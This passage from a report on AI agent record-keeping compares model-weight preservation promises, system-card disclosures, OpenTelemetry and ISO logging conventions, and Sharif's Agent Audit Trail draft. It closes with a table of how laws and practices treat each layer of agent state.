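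Anthropic made the clearest public promise to keep weights in November 2025, when it committed to preserving every model it has released publicly, and any future model with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This would let someone question an old model years later. But it's unclear whether the promise covers every checkpoint of an agent that changes nightly, because most of those versions would be in service for only a day.

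### What developers disclose about their agents

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and test results. It can contain important evidence about monitoring, as the GPT-6 Astra card did. But a card describes the model at release, and a card for one version of Cursor's Composer could be out of date within hours. Cards also tend to give more detail about test performance than about how long the developer keeps transcripts or what share of activity its monitors cover.

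*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents, mainly from public information:

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Discloses no results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Discloses no testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Offers no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

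Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs for many of the agents sold to businesses. Some developers may keep good records that they don't advertise, so these figures reflect only what outsiders can check. They also found that almost all the agents in the index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the companies that write the harness and store the memory usually don't have the model weights.

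### Formats for agent logs

When several companies each hold part of the record, a common format makes it easier to put the parts together. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats are common in software monitoring, has been developing conventions for generative AI. The 2025 versions have standard names for the model requested, the model that answered, the sampling settings, token counts and tool calls. They can also hold the system prompt and full messages, but software leaves these out by default. This protects privacy and saves space, but an agent can follow the format correctly and still produce a log that can't be used to replay anything. The 2025 conventions were still marked as under development and had no standard field for a hash of the model's weights.

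The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging by AI systems. Article 12 leaves open what providers should log, and a finished standard could give them a more definite answer. Until then, following a draft does little to show that a provider complies with Article 12.

The most detailed proposal for agents is the format in Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*. It is an individual Internet-Draft, so anyone could have submitted it and no standards body has endorsed it. The current version expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it.

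Sharif's draft requires every record to identify the agent, its software version, the session, the action, the outcome and the time. The language model's name is optional, and the draft has no field for a hash of the model's weights. The first record of a session should include a hash of the agent's configuration, and a later record can note that the configuration changed. Developers could use these records to track nightly updates, but two companies could follow the draft and still identify their weights in incompatible ways. The draft also has no specific record for a change to memory, so the harness would have to log it as something else, such as a tool call.

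To protect privacy, the draft bars records from containing raw inputs or outputs, which creates a bigger problem for investigators. The record of a shell command, for example, would contain the tool's name and a hash of the command, but not its text. Sharif allows developers to keep the full text in a separate system linked to the log, and this second system is essential for oversight.

The draft's account of the law is also unreliable. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26, and wrongly states that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards. The August 2026 start date it gives for high-risk systems was already out of date when this version appeared. Sharif recommends keeping high-risk logs for 12 months, which would have preserved the January note in the applicant-ranking example.

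This table compares how the laws and practices treat each layer of state. "Described" means that documents about the layer exist, not that anyone has to save it.

| Law or practice | Weights | Training state | Harness and prompts | Agent memory | Current context | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Described, with versions | Described; authorities can see the data | Described | Relevant events | Relevant events | No |
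| Code of Practice | Described; register of copies | Described | Described | No | Inputs behind a serious incident | No |
| FDA change plans | Planned changes described | Retraining method described | Planned changes described | Only if in the plan | No | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Software number | No | Software number | No | Certain driving events | No |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of theft or tampering that causes injury | No | No | No | No | No |
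| OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, 2025 | Anthropic keeps released models | No general promise | Customers' prompts, usually up to 30 days | Depends on the product | Usually up to 30 days | No general promise |
| OpenTelemetry, 2025 | Model name | No | Optional text | No specific field | Optional text | No |
| Sharif's draft | Optional model name | No | Version; recommended hash | No specific record | Optional hashes | No |
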